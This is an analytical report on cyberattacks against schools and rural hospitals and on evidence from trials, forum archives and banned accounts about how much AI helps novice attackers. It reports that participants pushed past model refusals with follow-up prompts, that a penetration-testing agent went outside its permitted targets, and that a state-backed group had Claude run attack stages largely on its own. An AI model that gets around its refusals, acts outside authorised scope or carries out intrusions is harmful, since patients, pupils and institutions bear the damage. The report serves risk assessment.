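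Schools and universities may have security policies but lack the staff or money to carry them out. One university interviewee, whose team had shrunk from five people to one, said more patching was necessary but "there's nobody there to do it". A secondary school said that school funding had not kept up with the rising price of security products. A primary school kept upgrading old machines because it could not justify throwing them out, though new ones would have been safer and saved time.

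Schools and universities also have many users they cannot control the way an employer controls staff. Only 20% of universities restrict access to university-owned devices, because students and researchers bring their own. Some low-skill attackers are the schools' own pupils. Of the secondary schools that had noticed a breach, 10% reported students getting into files or networks without permission.

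Hospitals also rely on old equipment. In a 2023 US health department review, 96% of hospitals said they were running outdated operating systems or software with known flaws. A scanner can outlast its original software by many years. The hospital may need the manufacturer's approval to change that software, and taking the machine out of service means cancelling appointments. The 96% figure doesn't show which hospitals are weakest, because a hospital with one old infusion pump counts the same as one where everything is old.

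More detailed evidence on small hospitals comes from Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, in *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape*, which Microsoft published in 2025. Microsoft's partners assessed more than 250 US rural hospitals that had signed up for free help. Only 43% passed on scanning for known flaws and fixing them promptly, and 29% adequately separated ordinary accounts from those with wide powers over the network. Fewer than 37% passed on managing individual computers and devices. (The paper also gives percentages for email security and two-factor login, without making clear whether they are rates of passing or failing.)

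These hospitals volunteered, so they may have been more worried about their security than others, or better organised. Microsoft also sells the products that would fix many of the faults. The assessors did not apply the same test to city hospitals or private firms, so the results show that many rural hospitals are weak, but not that they are weaker than other organisations. Organisations in general are slow to fix flaws. Verizon found that they fully fixed only 26% of the most dangerous known flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so.

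The low cost of better defenses does seem peculiar to rural hospitals. Burchfield and colleagues estimate that an independent hospital with about 50 beds could reach a passing score for $30,000 to $40,000, and that all 2,100 rural hospitals could do so for a total of $70 million to $75 million. The alternative can be an attack like the one on the Oregon hospital, Sky Lakes Medical Center, where ransomware disrupted clinical work for 28 days in 2020. The nearest other hospital was 72 miles away. Sky Lakes refused to pay the ransom, had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers, and took six months to enter its paper records into the system.

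About 4% of US hospitals suffered an attack in the six years to 2021, or a little under 0.7% a year. At $10 million an attack, the expected loss would be some $67,000 a year, well above the one-off cost of the basic repairs. Small hospitals were attacked less often and have less equipment to replace, so their expected loss might be a third of that or lower. Even then, the repairs would pay for themselves within a few years if they stopped most attacks. But half of rural hospitals were losing money in 2024, and an administrator struggling to pay staff may reasonably put off spending money to prevent an attack that probably won't happen this year. One hospital's director of information systems told Microsoft that, without help, the department would have needed 18 to 24 months just to start on its main problems.

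### PowerSchool and Change Healthcare

Better security at each school and hospital would have done little against two of the largest recent attacks, because the intruders went through a supplier.

PowerSchool sells software that many North American schools use to keep pupils' records. In December 2024 Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, used a contractor's stolen login to get into its systems. American prosecutors said the stolen data covered more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, and included medical details and social security numbers. The company received a demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin and paid a ransom, but extortionists later contacted individual school districts with the same data. A court sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse records that school districts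 were still discovering how much data they had lost, and sending notices, throughout 2025.

Lane was young but not quite a beginner, as he also admitted trying to extort a telecoms company earlier. The case shows that such an attack requires little skill, though not that anyone who buys a stolen login could have done the same. An intruder also has to recognise what the login gives access to and know how to make money from the data.

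Change Healthcare, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024, an affiliate of the ransomware group BlackCat used a stolen login to enter a remote access portal that had no two-factor check. The company shut down its systems, and hospitals across the country could not bill insurers or get their approval for treatment. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by their trade association that March, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care and 94% reported a financial effect. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put the attack's total cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. The data theft affected about 193 million people, more than half the US population.

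| | PowerSchool | Change Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A 19-year-old student | An affiliate of a ransomware group |
| Weakness | Stolen login | Stolen login, no two-factor check |
| People whose data was taken | Over 70 million | About 193 million |
| Known cost | About $14 million in restitution | About $3.1 billion |
| Main disruption | Stolen records, later extortion | Weeks without billing and approvals |

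Neither attack needed AI or an advanced exploit, so people could already do enormous harm without them. This complicates both the rival view that the largest events depend on rare expertise and the claim about poorly defended institutions. Schools and hospitals bore much of the harm, but the security failures were at large companies with their own security staff, one of which had left a login without a second authentication step. If more such attacks are coming, protecting a few dozen suppliers might do more good than protecting thousands of schools one at a time.

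For the same reason, AI would add little to the technical side of attacks like these. Any larger contribution would have to come from other kinds of help, such as helping more people spot the one valuable login among the many on sale or work through the stolen data quickly.

Similar openings are common. Verizon found that breaches involving a third party rose by 60% in a year, to 48% of the total. Only 23% of the third-party companies in one sample had fully fixed missing or faulty two-factor checks on their cloud accounts. Schools are poorly placed to check their suppliers. A staff member at one British primary school told DSIT's interviewers that the school asked nothing of suppliers "except a pleasant telephone manner". In the first half of 2026, a breach at the education software company Instructure affected 275 million users, according to one official listing in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's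 *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). That breach alone put education far ahead of every other sector in the number of people affected.

Advanced exploits can also reach educational institutions through their suppliers' software. In late summer 2025, a well-known ransomware gang used a zero-day in Oracle's business software to extort more than 100 organisations, and Verizon notes that they were heavily concentrated in education.

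### Lost teaching and other harm to schools

Evidence on how attacks affect pupils is much thinner than evidence on how they affect patients. The best-known American figures come from a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. State and local officials told it that schools lost three days to three weeks of learning after an attack and took two to nine months to recover. Reported financial losses ranged from $50,000 to $1 million per district.

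Those ranges come from reported cases, with no average or comparison group. Auditors are most likely to hear about the worst attacks, so a typical attack may well lose a school less than three days of teaching. The British survey partly supports this guess. Among schools that had noticed a breach or attack, 33% of primaries and 45% of secondaries reported effects such as interrupted work or extra staff time, but DSIT did not publish the number of teaching days lost.

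No study seems to have measured the effect of cyberattacks on pupils' test results the way Neprash and colleagues measured their effect on deaths among hospital patients. The same design could work in principle, but pupils take most standard tests once a year, so the effect of a few days' closure in October would be hard to detect in results from the next May. An attack that destroyed coursework just before an exam would be easier to study and would probably matter more to the pupils affected.

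Stolen records cause a different kind of harm, which may last longer. A seven-year-old whose social security number is for sale may not find out until applying for a loan at eighteen. Nobody has followed the PowerSchool pupils for long enough to know how often this happens. The known harm is smaller for schools than for hospitals, but more of it is still unknown, so comparing the two is partly guesswork.

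### Mandatory security rules for US hospitals

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already requires American hospitals to protect patient data. It leaves each organisation a good deal of freedom to decide what protection is reasonable. The health department last made major changes to the rule in 2013, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Providers Fret Over Cost of Cybersecurity in Privacy Rule* (2026).

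In January 2025 the department proposed stricter rules that would require hospitals, and the companies that handle their data, to use two-factor login, which the Change Healthcare portal lacked. They would also have to encrypt more data, keep a map of their networks, test for flaws and prepare detailed recovery plans. Oversight of suppliers would tighten too, according to the law firm Clark Hill's summary, *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*.

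The department received nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined a letter asking it to withdraw the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. They objected mainly to the expense, which critics put in the billions of dollars, and to deadlines they considered unrealistic. The estimate of $70 to 75 million for rural hospitals suggests that the most urgent repairs would cost far less, though the rule would also cover clinics, insurers and data processors and would demand much more of them.

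Some objections were about the proposal's wording. The EHR Association, a group of electronic health record software makers, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal requires encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

The department has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, and its status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), takes the new date to mean that the department still intends to finish at least some of the rule. The old rule remains in force meanwhile. Under the proposal, organisations would have about eight months after publication to comply, so even if the department keeps to its timetable, hospitals and their suppliers will not have to meet the new requirements until 2028.

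## A randomised trial of AI help for novice attackers

Records of attacks on hospitals and schools seldom show whether the attacker used AI, and they cannot show what the same person would have managed without it. An experiment gives better evidence on both points because the researchers decide who gets the AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned such an experiment from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre and colleagues ran it from September 2025 to January 2026 and published the results in May 2026.

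### Who took part and what they did

The trial had 157 participants in two tiers, novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cyber security. It aimed to learn about attackers less skilled than expert hackers. Participants were randomly assigned, half to work with access to AI and half without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to hack with AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't.

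The AI group used leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, according to RAND's follow-up paper by Sperisen and colleagues. A chatbot can explain a technique or write some code, but the user still has to run the code, understand the output and decide what to do next.

Participants attempted three simulated attacks of increasing difficulty, which tested skills in network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Each was a "capture the flag" challenge, a standard hacking exercise in which people prove they have broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Questions led participants through each attack from beginning to end, so the researchers could measure whether they finished, how far they got and how long they took.

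### Small gains on the easiest attack

| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest attack | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder attacks | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The estimates for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Aguirre and colleagues describe the larger gain for novices as "limited evidence" of skill-levelling, the tendency of AI to help weaker workers more than stronger ones. Other studies have found this tendency in ordinary jobs.

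Taken at face value, the novices' gains could let a beginner break into about three times as many easy targets in a week. This assumes that the beginner went from succeeding at half of all attempts to succeeding at 68%, and also worked 2.2 times as fast.

The speed figures are less reliable than the completion figures because they cover only people who finished, and AI may change who finishes. If AI helps slow beginners finish an attack they would otherwise have abandoned, the finishers with AI include weaker people than the finishers without it, and the comparison understates how much AI speeds up any one person.

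### What "not significant" means in a trial this size

Whether a real effect turns out statistically significant depends heavily on the number of participants. For a difference between two completion rates, the usual margin of error is:

95% margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. If the two tiers were about the same size, each had roughly 40 people with AI and 40 without. With completion rates near one half, the margin comes to 22 percentage points. An estimate of 18 points would then be compatible with a true effect anywhere from −4 to +40, which runs from a slight hindrance to an enormous help. (The margin is narrower when few people succeed. It would be about 17 points for completion rates of 10% and 28%.)

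Even if AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 points, a trial with groups of this size would produce a significant result only a little more than a third of the time. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming each true effect equals its estimate and completion rates are near one half.

| Question about the easiest attack | Estimated effect | People needed | People in the trial |
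|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help novices complete it? | 18 points | 240 | About 80 |
| Does AI help technical participants complete it? | 5 points | 3,100 | About 80 |
| Does AI help novices more than technical participants? | 13 points | 1,900 | 157 |

The claim that AI helps the least skilled most depends on the last row. Comparing two effects is much harder than measuring one because the errors in both add up. The 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 31 points, so the trial was far too small to confirm or refute the claim. The trial does count against a very large effect, because 40 people per group would have been more than enough to show it if the chatbots of 2025 had let nearly every novice complete an attack that most could not complete alone.

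The results for the harder attacks are even less useful for judging who gains more, because both groups scored about zero. A biology trial had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices on a sequence of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of those with AI completed (about four people), compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of that size would probably not have detected it.

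Still, the near-total failure on the harder attacks shows that in 2025 a chatbot and a working day were not enough for a non-expert, even a fairly technical one, to carry out a difficult intrusion. The trial included no experts, so it cannot test the rival view about advanced exploits.

### Getting started and getting through

Novices gained most from AI help on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help equally at every step. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. A beginner who doesn't know what to type first may give up, and an explanation could prevent that without making the later steps easier.

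In terms of Murray and colleagues' formula, onboarding mainly increases the number of attackers and how often each one tries, while execution increases the chance that an attempt succeeds. Having more people try does more harm to organisations that fall to the first competent attempt than to those where attacks still stall halfway.

The criminal market is also a reason to worry less about onboarding. If the early questions in the trial match the early stages of a real intrusion, then the chatbots helped most with what criminals could already buy, and less with turning a stolen password into control of a network. Compared with what a beginner could do by spending a few hundred dollars on that market, the uplift might be smaller than 18 points. But a buyer has to know that the market exists and trust it enough to pay, and a curious pupil with a free chatbot may do neither.

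RAND's recommendations follow the onboarding result fairly closely. Aguirre and colleagues advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer. They also want future measurements to focus on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

### Refusals, time and motive

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at some point, and 40% of those people, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed participants down, so the trial measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on. This is the right measure for a criminal who uses the same commercial products, but it underestimates the help available to one who has a model without such safeguards.

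The effect of the time limit is harder to guess. A real intruder can spend weeks on a target. More time might have raised the measured uplift by letting the AI group finish the harder attacks, or lowered it by letting the control group catch up on the easiest one. Participants also stood to gain nothing from a ransom, so if AI helped partly by keeping them motivated, it may matter less to an intruder who expects to be paid. The results also pool several models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already dated when the trial began, so the best model probably helped somewhat more than the average.

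Some of these difficulties affect the whole field. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials about the problems they meet at each stage, from design to documentation. One solution they describe is standard libraries of tasks, which would let researchers compare trials. At present, nearly every trial uses its own tasks, definition of a novice and measure of success.

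### Other experiments with human hackers

Meta ran an earlier test, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3 (2024)*, on 62 of its own employees, 31 of them experts in attacking systems. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)* reports no significant uplift for either experts or novices. The design was weak because everyone had the AI second, when they were more practised but also more tired, and any difference in difficulty between the two challenges would look like an effect of AI. The "novices" also had to be able to use a Linux terminal, which most people can't do.

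Che, Poveda and colleagues provide clearer support for skill-levelling in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. They gave 38 novices eight small attack scenarios. With code written by mid-2025 models, participants got 0.88 steps further on average than with the internet alone (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps lets researchers detect effects that a count of completed attacks would miss, because partial progress raises the score. But an intruder who gets one step further and then stops has done little harm.

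Che and colleagues also compared the two groups task by task. They estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with AI code would outdo a random one without it. The interval, 46% to 72%, included 50%, which would mean no effect, so the result was not significant. Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of that may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, those who had a bad day would tend to improve on the next attempt anyway.

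Results from a large contest suggest the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that sells cyber security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the less skilled teams that used it may have been weaker to begin with than those that didn't. Both findings may also be right, because ready-made code is easy for a beginner to use, whereas directing an agent through a long contest may take some judgement about when it has gone wrong.

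The strongest result so far comes from people with experience. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 participants for a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses. They paired people of similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated company network and earned points for each security problem they demonstrated.

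| Results after eight hours | With the AI agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Demonstrated a problem on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

AI raised the share of participants who reached the internal network by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26. The study had a quarter as many participants as RAND's but found a clear effect because the effect was so much larger. The participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The median score was more than four times as high with AI, but the highest score came from someone working without it. It looks as if AI narrowed the skill gap within this group, though the highest score depends on a single person.

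Several things could explain why these gains were so much larger than RAND's. The agent carried out the steps itself, the model was newer, and the researchers picked one that seldom refused. The participants also knew how to use what the agent found. When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent alone, it scored 76 points and found many faults at the edge of the network, but never got into the internal network. People working with it intervened 1,131 times in total, most often to tell it what to do next. The agent needed this human direction to get inside, and the study cannot show whether a novice could have provided it.

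### The same attacks with 2026 agents

In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's three challenges to an AI agent running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. These included the attacks that almost nobody had completed months earlier with eight hours and a chatbot. (At least one run had an unfair advantage, because the model made use of progress that a different model had left behind on the target.)

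Researchers ran the agent themselves, without novices, so this was not a second trial. If an agent always succeeds, the uplift is 100% minus the person's success rate without AI. On the harder attacks, novices and technical people both started from about zero, so both would gain nearly 100 points. Novices would gain more only on the easiest attack, where they had been further behind. Only experts who could already do all three attacks would have little to gain. This supports the idea that AI lowers the barrier for unskilled attackers, but a much wider group than beginners would benefit.

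The agent succeeded alone in RAND's capture-the-flag challenges but not in Yu and colleagues' network, perhaps because a capture-the-flag challenge has one known goal and a route that certainly exists. A real hospital network is more like the one Yu and colleagues used. Nobody defended the systems in either study, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include active defenders. The lack of defenders is a serious flaw when applying the results to a bank, but a smaller one for a rural hospital with nobody watching the network at night.

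General measures of AI progress also suggest that the trial is out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from GPT-5 is roughly twelvefold, although the newer figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

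The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Also, most of METR's tasks are software work rather than hacking.

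Measurements specific to hacking show somewhat slower growth. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, down from 8 months in November 2025, and newer models then improved faster than that trend too, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the doubling time stayed at either 5.7 or 4.7 months from August 2025 to December 2026, the length of task grew between seven and eleven times. By then GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

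Human trials can hardly keep up with advances in AI. RAND's trial took about five months to run and another four to publish, and by then its researchers had already seen an agent complete all the challenges. No published trial seems to have given a late-2026 agent to real novices. The 18-point estimate is therefore best read as a measure of how much chatbots helped beginners in 2025, and it probably underestimates how much an agent could help them now.

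## Criminals' use of AI in forum posts and banned accounts

Participants in an experiment attack because researchers ask them to, using whatever AI the researchers supply, whereas criminals can pick the cheapest or most familiar tool, with or without AI. Two large records from 2026, one of posts on cybercrime forums and one of accounts that Anthropic banned for misusing its Claude models, give some idea of what criminals pick. The academics who studied the forum posts concluded that AI has changed little and mostly helps people who already have skills. Anthropic concluded from the banned accounts that AI now does difficult technical work for less skilled people.

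### What forum users write about AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million forum posts from over 15 years. Some of the forums are on the ordinary web and others are on the dark web, which requires anonymity software to reach. Their users discuss hacking, but also romance scams, cheating in video games and ways to push fraudulent websites up the search rankings.

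The researchers searched for the names of AI products and for general words such as "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They dropped every thread that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to the cut-off date of 10 December 2025. Such a broad search must have caught many threads that have little to do with AI, because a post advertising a new model of phone would also match.

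The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. About 80% of its picks were relevant, but its labels for what people were saying were nearly always wrong. For example, it labelled 106 threads as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. An accurate count of such cases would have been the most direct measure of help for beginners, but the labels were so unreliable that the researchers did not analyse the counts. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions, which makes it less likely that the team overlooked a common use of AI.

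Hughes and colleagues found plenty of curiosity about AI but little disruption. People who used it for coding mostly replaced older habits, such as pasting in code from elsewhere or consulting a cheat sheet. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, those who could already program benefited most, because the tools still take considerable knowledge to use well.

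Low-skill users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. This is plausible because criminal sellers have spent years packaging their tools with help for customers who can't operate them, whereas a beginner who gets faulty code from a chatbot has to find the fault.

Chatbots sold as "Dark AI" did not help much either. Their sellers claim to have removed the safeguards, and sometimes to have trained the model on hacking material. Forum users asked for free access and speculated at length about the future of hacking, but the researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners learning from these products or building working tools with them. There may also have been fewer distinct products than the advertising suggested. Lin and colleagues, whom Hughes and colleagues cite, examined 212 such services in 2023 and found that they ran on only eight underlying services.

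Newcomers to the forums valued the friendships and their identity as hackers as much as the knowledge, but a chatbot offers mainly knowledge.

Hughes and colleagues regard writing code as a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, where success depends more on managing customers, keeping servers running and turning the proceeds into usable money. Writing code may therefore not be what holds most criminals back, just as Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that writing the emails was never what limited phishing. AI had its clearest effects in schemes that were already highly automated, such as search engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams, which can hurt many people but don't shut down hospitals.

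### Two imagined futures

Hughes and colleagues compare these findings with two possible futures. In the more extreme one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a science fiction series, a person could buy a package of AI agents that does the work of a whole criminal gang. The agents would do most of the jobs that criminals now hire each other to do, and the trade would reorganise around them. Even then, the researchers expect that criminals would need some human labour, because the tools would be unreliable, and that rival gangs would compete for the same infected computers and customers.

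The milder future is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means telling a model in ordinary language what a program should do and paying little attention to the code. Skilled criminals would work somewhat faster, and beginners would flood the market with poor tools they did not understand, but the business of cybercrime would stay much the same. Beginners would also find it easier to start, but the researchers found that AI had not significantly reduced the skill needed to enter, so they think even "vibercrime" may exaggerate the change so far.

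They are also sceptical of laboratory tests, because what experienced researchers achieve with good equipment may be too hard for an ordinary criminal, or may cost more than an old script that works. This objection is reasonable for elaborate demonstrations but weaker for the agent that Sperisen and colleagues ran, which was cheap and needed no expert instructions.

The researchers in the forum study did not try to establish whether anyone had committed a crime with AI, and they left out organised crime groups and state hackers. Forum users can also boast about failures or keep quiet about successes. Someone who has found a profitable method and doesn't want competitors seems more likely to keep quiet.

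AI could also add to cybercrime by threatening people's jobs. Many forum users have day jobs in IT and were afraid of losing them to AI. The University of Edinburgh says this could push them and others further into crime. That would add attackers who can already program, even if AI had not helped any beginners.

### What banned users asked Claude to do

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more accounts over the year, but the analysis covers only those with enough detail to match the user's activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, or "techniques", such as disguising a harmful file.

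Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 banned accounts (67.3%) used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", meaning getting from one computer to others inside a breached network. So most of the banned users, like most of the forum users who tried AI for coding, wanted help with programming.

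Lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network, matters more to the claim about low-skill attackers, because beginners can't buy it as easily as they can buy a stolen password or rent ransomware. Only about one in fifteen banned accounts used Claude for it.

Anthropic gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, using its own formula that adds together the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Because the parts are added, not multiplied, an account can score high on two of them and zero on the third. Someone who builds working malware but never uses it still gets a substantial score. Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

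The share of accounts that the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If the two halves contain similar numbers of accounts, a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may not mean that criminals became more dangerous, however, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The size of the rise also depends on where the company draws the line between low and medium risk. If the scores follow a bell curve, an upward shift of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce it.

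The techniques changed much less than the scores did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Searching for valid user accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit Anthropic's view that criminals are applying AI later in their attacks, but they are modest. A small shift in techniques may have moved many accounts into medium risk, or the rise in scores may have come mostly from the parts that depend on the company's judgement of threat and impact.

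### Techniques and skill

Anthropic's most direct evidence about beginners is that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score and accounts for about 8% of its variation. Anthropic infers that AI can now do highly technical work for people who could not do it themselves.

The gap of four techniques is small, but possibly for reasons unrelated to how much AI helps. A beginner who made a few crude requests and gave up would probably have left too little detail for Anthropic to include the account, so the least skilled people in the data are likely to be unusually persistent. Experts can use many techniques without asking Claude, and those don't appear in the data. Skill is also hard to judge when the model is doing much of the work, and misjudging it would make the groups look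 more alike than they are.

A count of techniques also doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded. One piece of malware may involve several techniques and fail on its first target. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill users turned to Claude during live operations in the second half of the year. This bears more directly on the claim, but they don't say how many users did so.

A state-sponsored espionage group whose campaign Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the highest score in the data, 100. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts each used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the system it built around Claude, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and choose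 the next step, with people intervening at only a few points.

Hughes and colleagues are less impressed by such cases. They cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate, and they note that the striking examples nearly always involve states or groups linked to them. Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, the case fits poorly with the claim that AI helps beginners most, because the user who most concerned the company was a state-backed group able to build a complicated system of its own.

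### Why the two records differ

| | Forum posts | Banned accounts |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Users of cybercrime forums | People Anthropic caught misusing Claude |
| Period | November 2022 to 10 December 2025 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Size | 97,895 threads, 3,203 read closely | 832 accounts |
| AI used | Any, with ChatGPT mentioned most | Claude only, with 80% using its coding agent |
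| Type of evidence | What people wrote to each other | What people asked the model to do |
| Likely to miss | Quiet successes, closed gangs, solitary beginners | Other companies' models, undetected users, people who soon gave up |

Much of the disagreement may arise because forums and Anthropic's data cover different people. Forums include people who tried AI and found it useless, as well as people who never tried it. Anthropic's data include only people who used Claude enough to get caught and leave a detailed trail. Suppose 100,000 criminals experiment with AI and 1,000 get a lot out of it. A researcher reading forums would correctly conclude that AI does little for most criminals, while a company looking at the 1,000 would be just as correct to conclude that some criminals have become more dangerous.

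The forum study is particularly likely to miss beginners who learn to hack alone from a chatbot, because they have no need to join a forum. Its finding that newcomers learn through social ties therefore describes people who had already chosen to seek out others. If AI is creating a new type of solitary attacker, forum posts are a poor place to look for them.

The two records also cover different periods, overlapping for only about nine months, roughly a quarter of the forum study's span. Most of the forum threads date from when criminals used chatbots that wrote code for them to paste, and threads about AI coding assistants became more common only towards the end. By contrast, 80% of the banned accounts used Claude Code, an agent that can both write and run code. RAND's trial differs from its later test of an agent in the same way.

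Newer tools can't be the whole explanation, however. Guru and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk scores between people who used only the chat window and people who used the coding agent. If agents had greatly expanded what low-skill attackers could do, agent users should have scored higher. The score may be too crude to detect the difference, though, since it measures concern and not success. Agent sessions may also leave more detailed records than chats, which would make agent users more likely to be among the 832 and would exaggerate how common agents are among criminals.

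Each side also has a stake in its conclusion. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". Anthropic sells the model it describes, and a report on dangerous misuse makes the model look powerful and the company look vigilant. But Anthropic also admits in the report that hundreds of criminals got some use out of its product, which companies usually prefer not to publish.

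The academics began with strong opinions of their own. They call scenarios of AI breaking loose and seizing infrastructure "effectively science fiction", and their theory of cybercrime predicts that new technology will spread slowly and that most experiments will fail. But other academics can apply to use CrimeBB and check the findings. Anthropic has published its results in anonymised form, but outsiders can't check how it judged a user's skill or which accounts it left out.

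### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (14 October 2026) reports a far larger role for AI. The number comes from a survey for Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, whose public summary states that "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way". The summary does not define "weaponized". More narrowly, it reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems.

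These add up to exactly 84%. Semperis does not say that it combined them, but if it did, more than half of the headline figure concerns AI as a target. An attacker who gets information out of a company's badly secured AI assistant has not necessarily used any AI to do it. Most readers would not expect the headline figure to include such attacks, so 40% would be closer to what they understand by it. The attacks are still a real problem, and Hughes and colleagues think poorly secured AI systems at legitimate companies are a more pressing risk than criminals' own use of AI.

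Even the 40% figure measures what victims believe. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*). Victims can seldom reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a deceptive email or a piece of malware. A respondent might reasonably guess AI because the email was fluent, or because AI was in the news.

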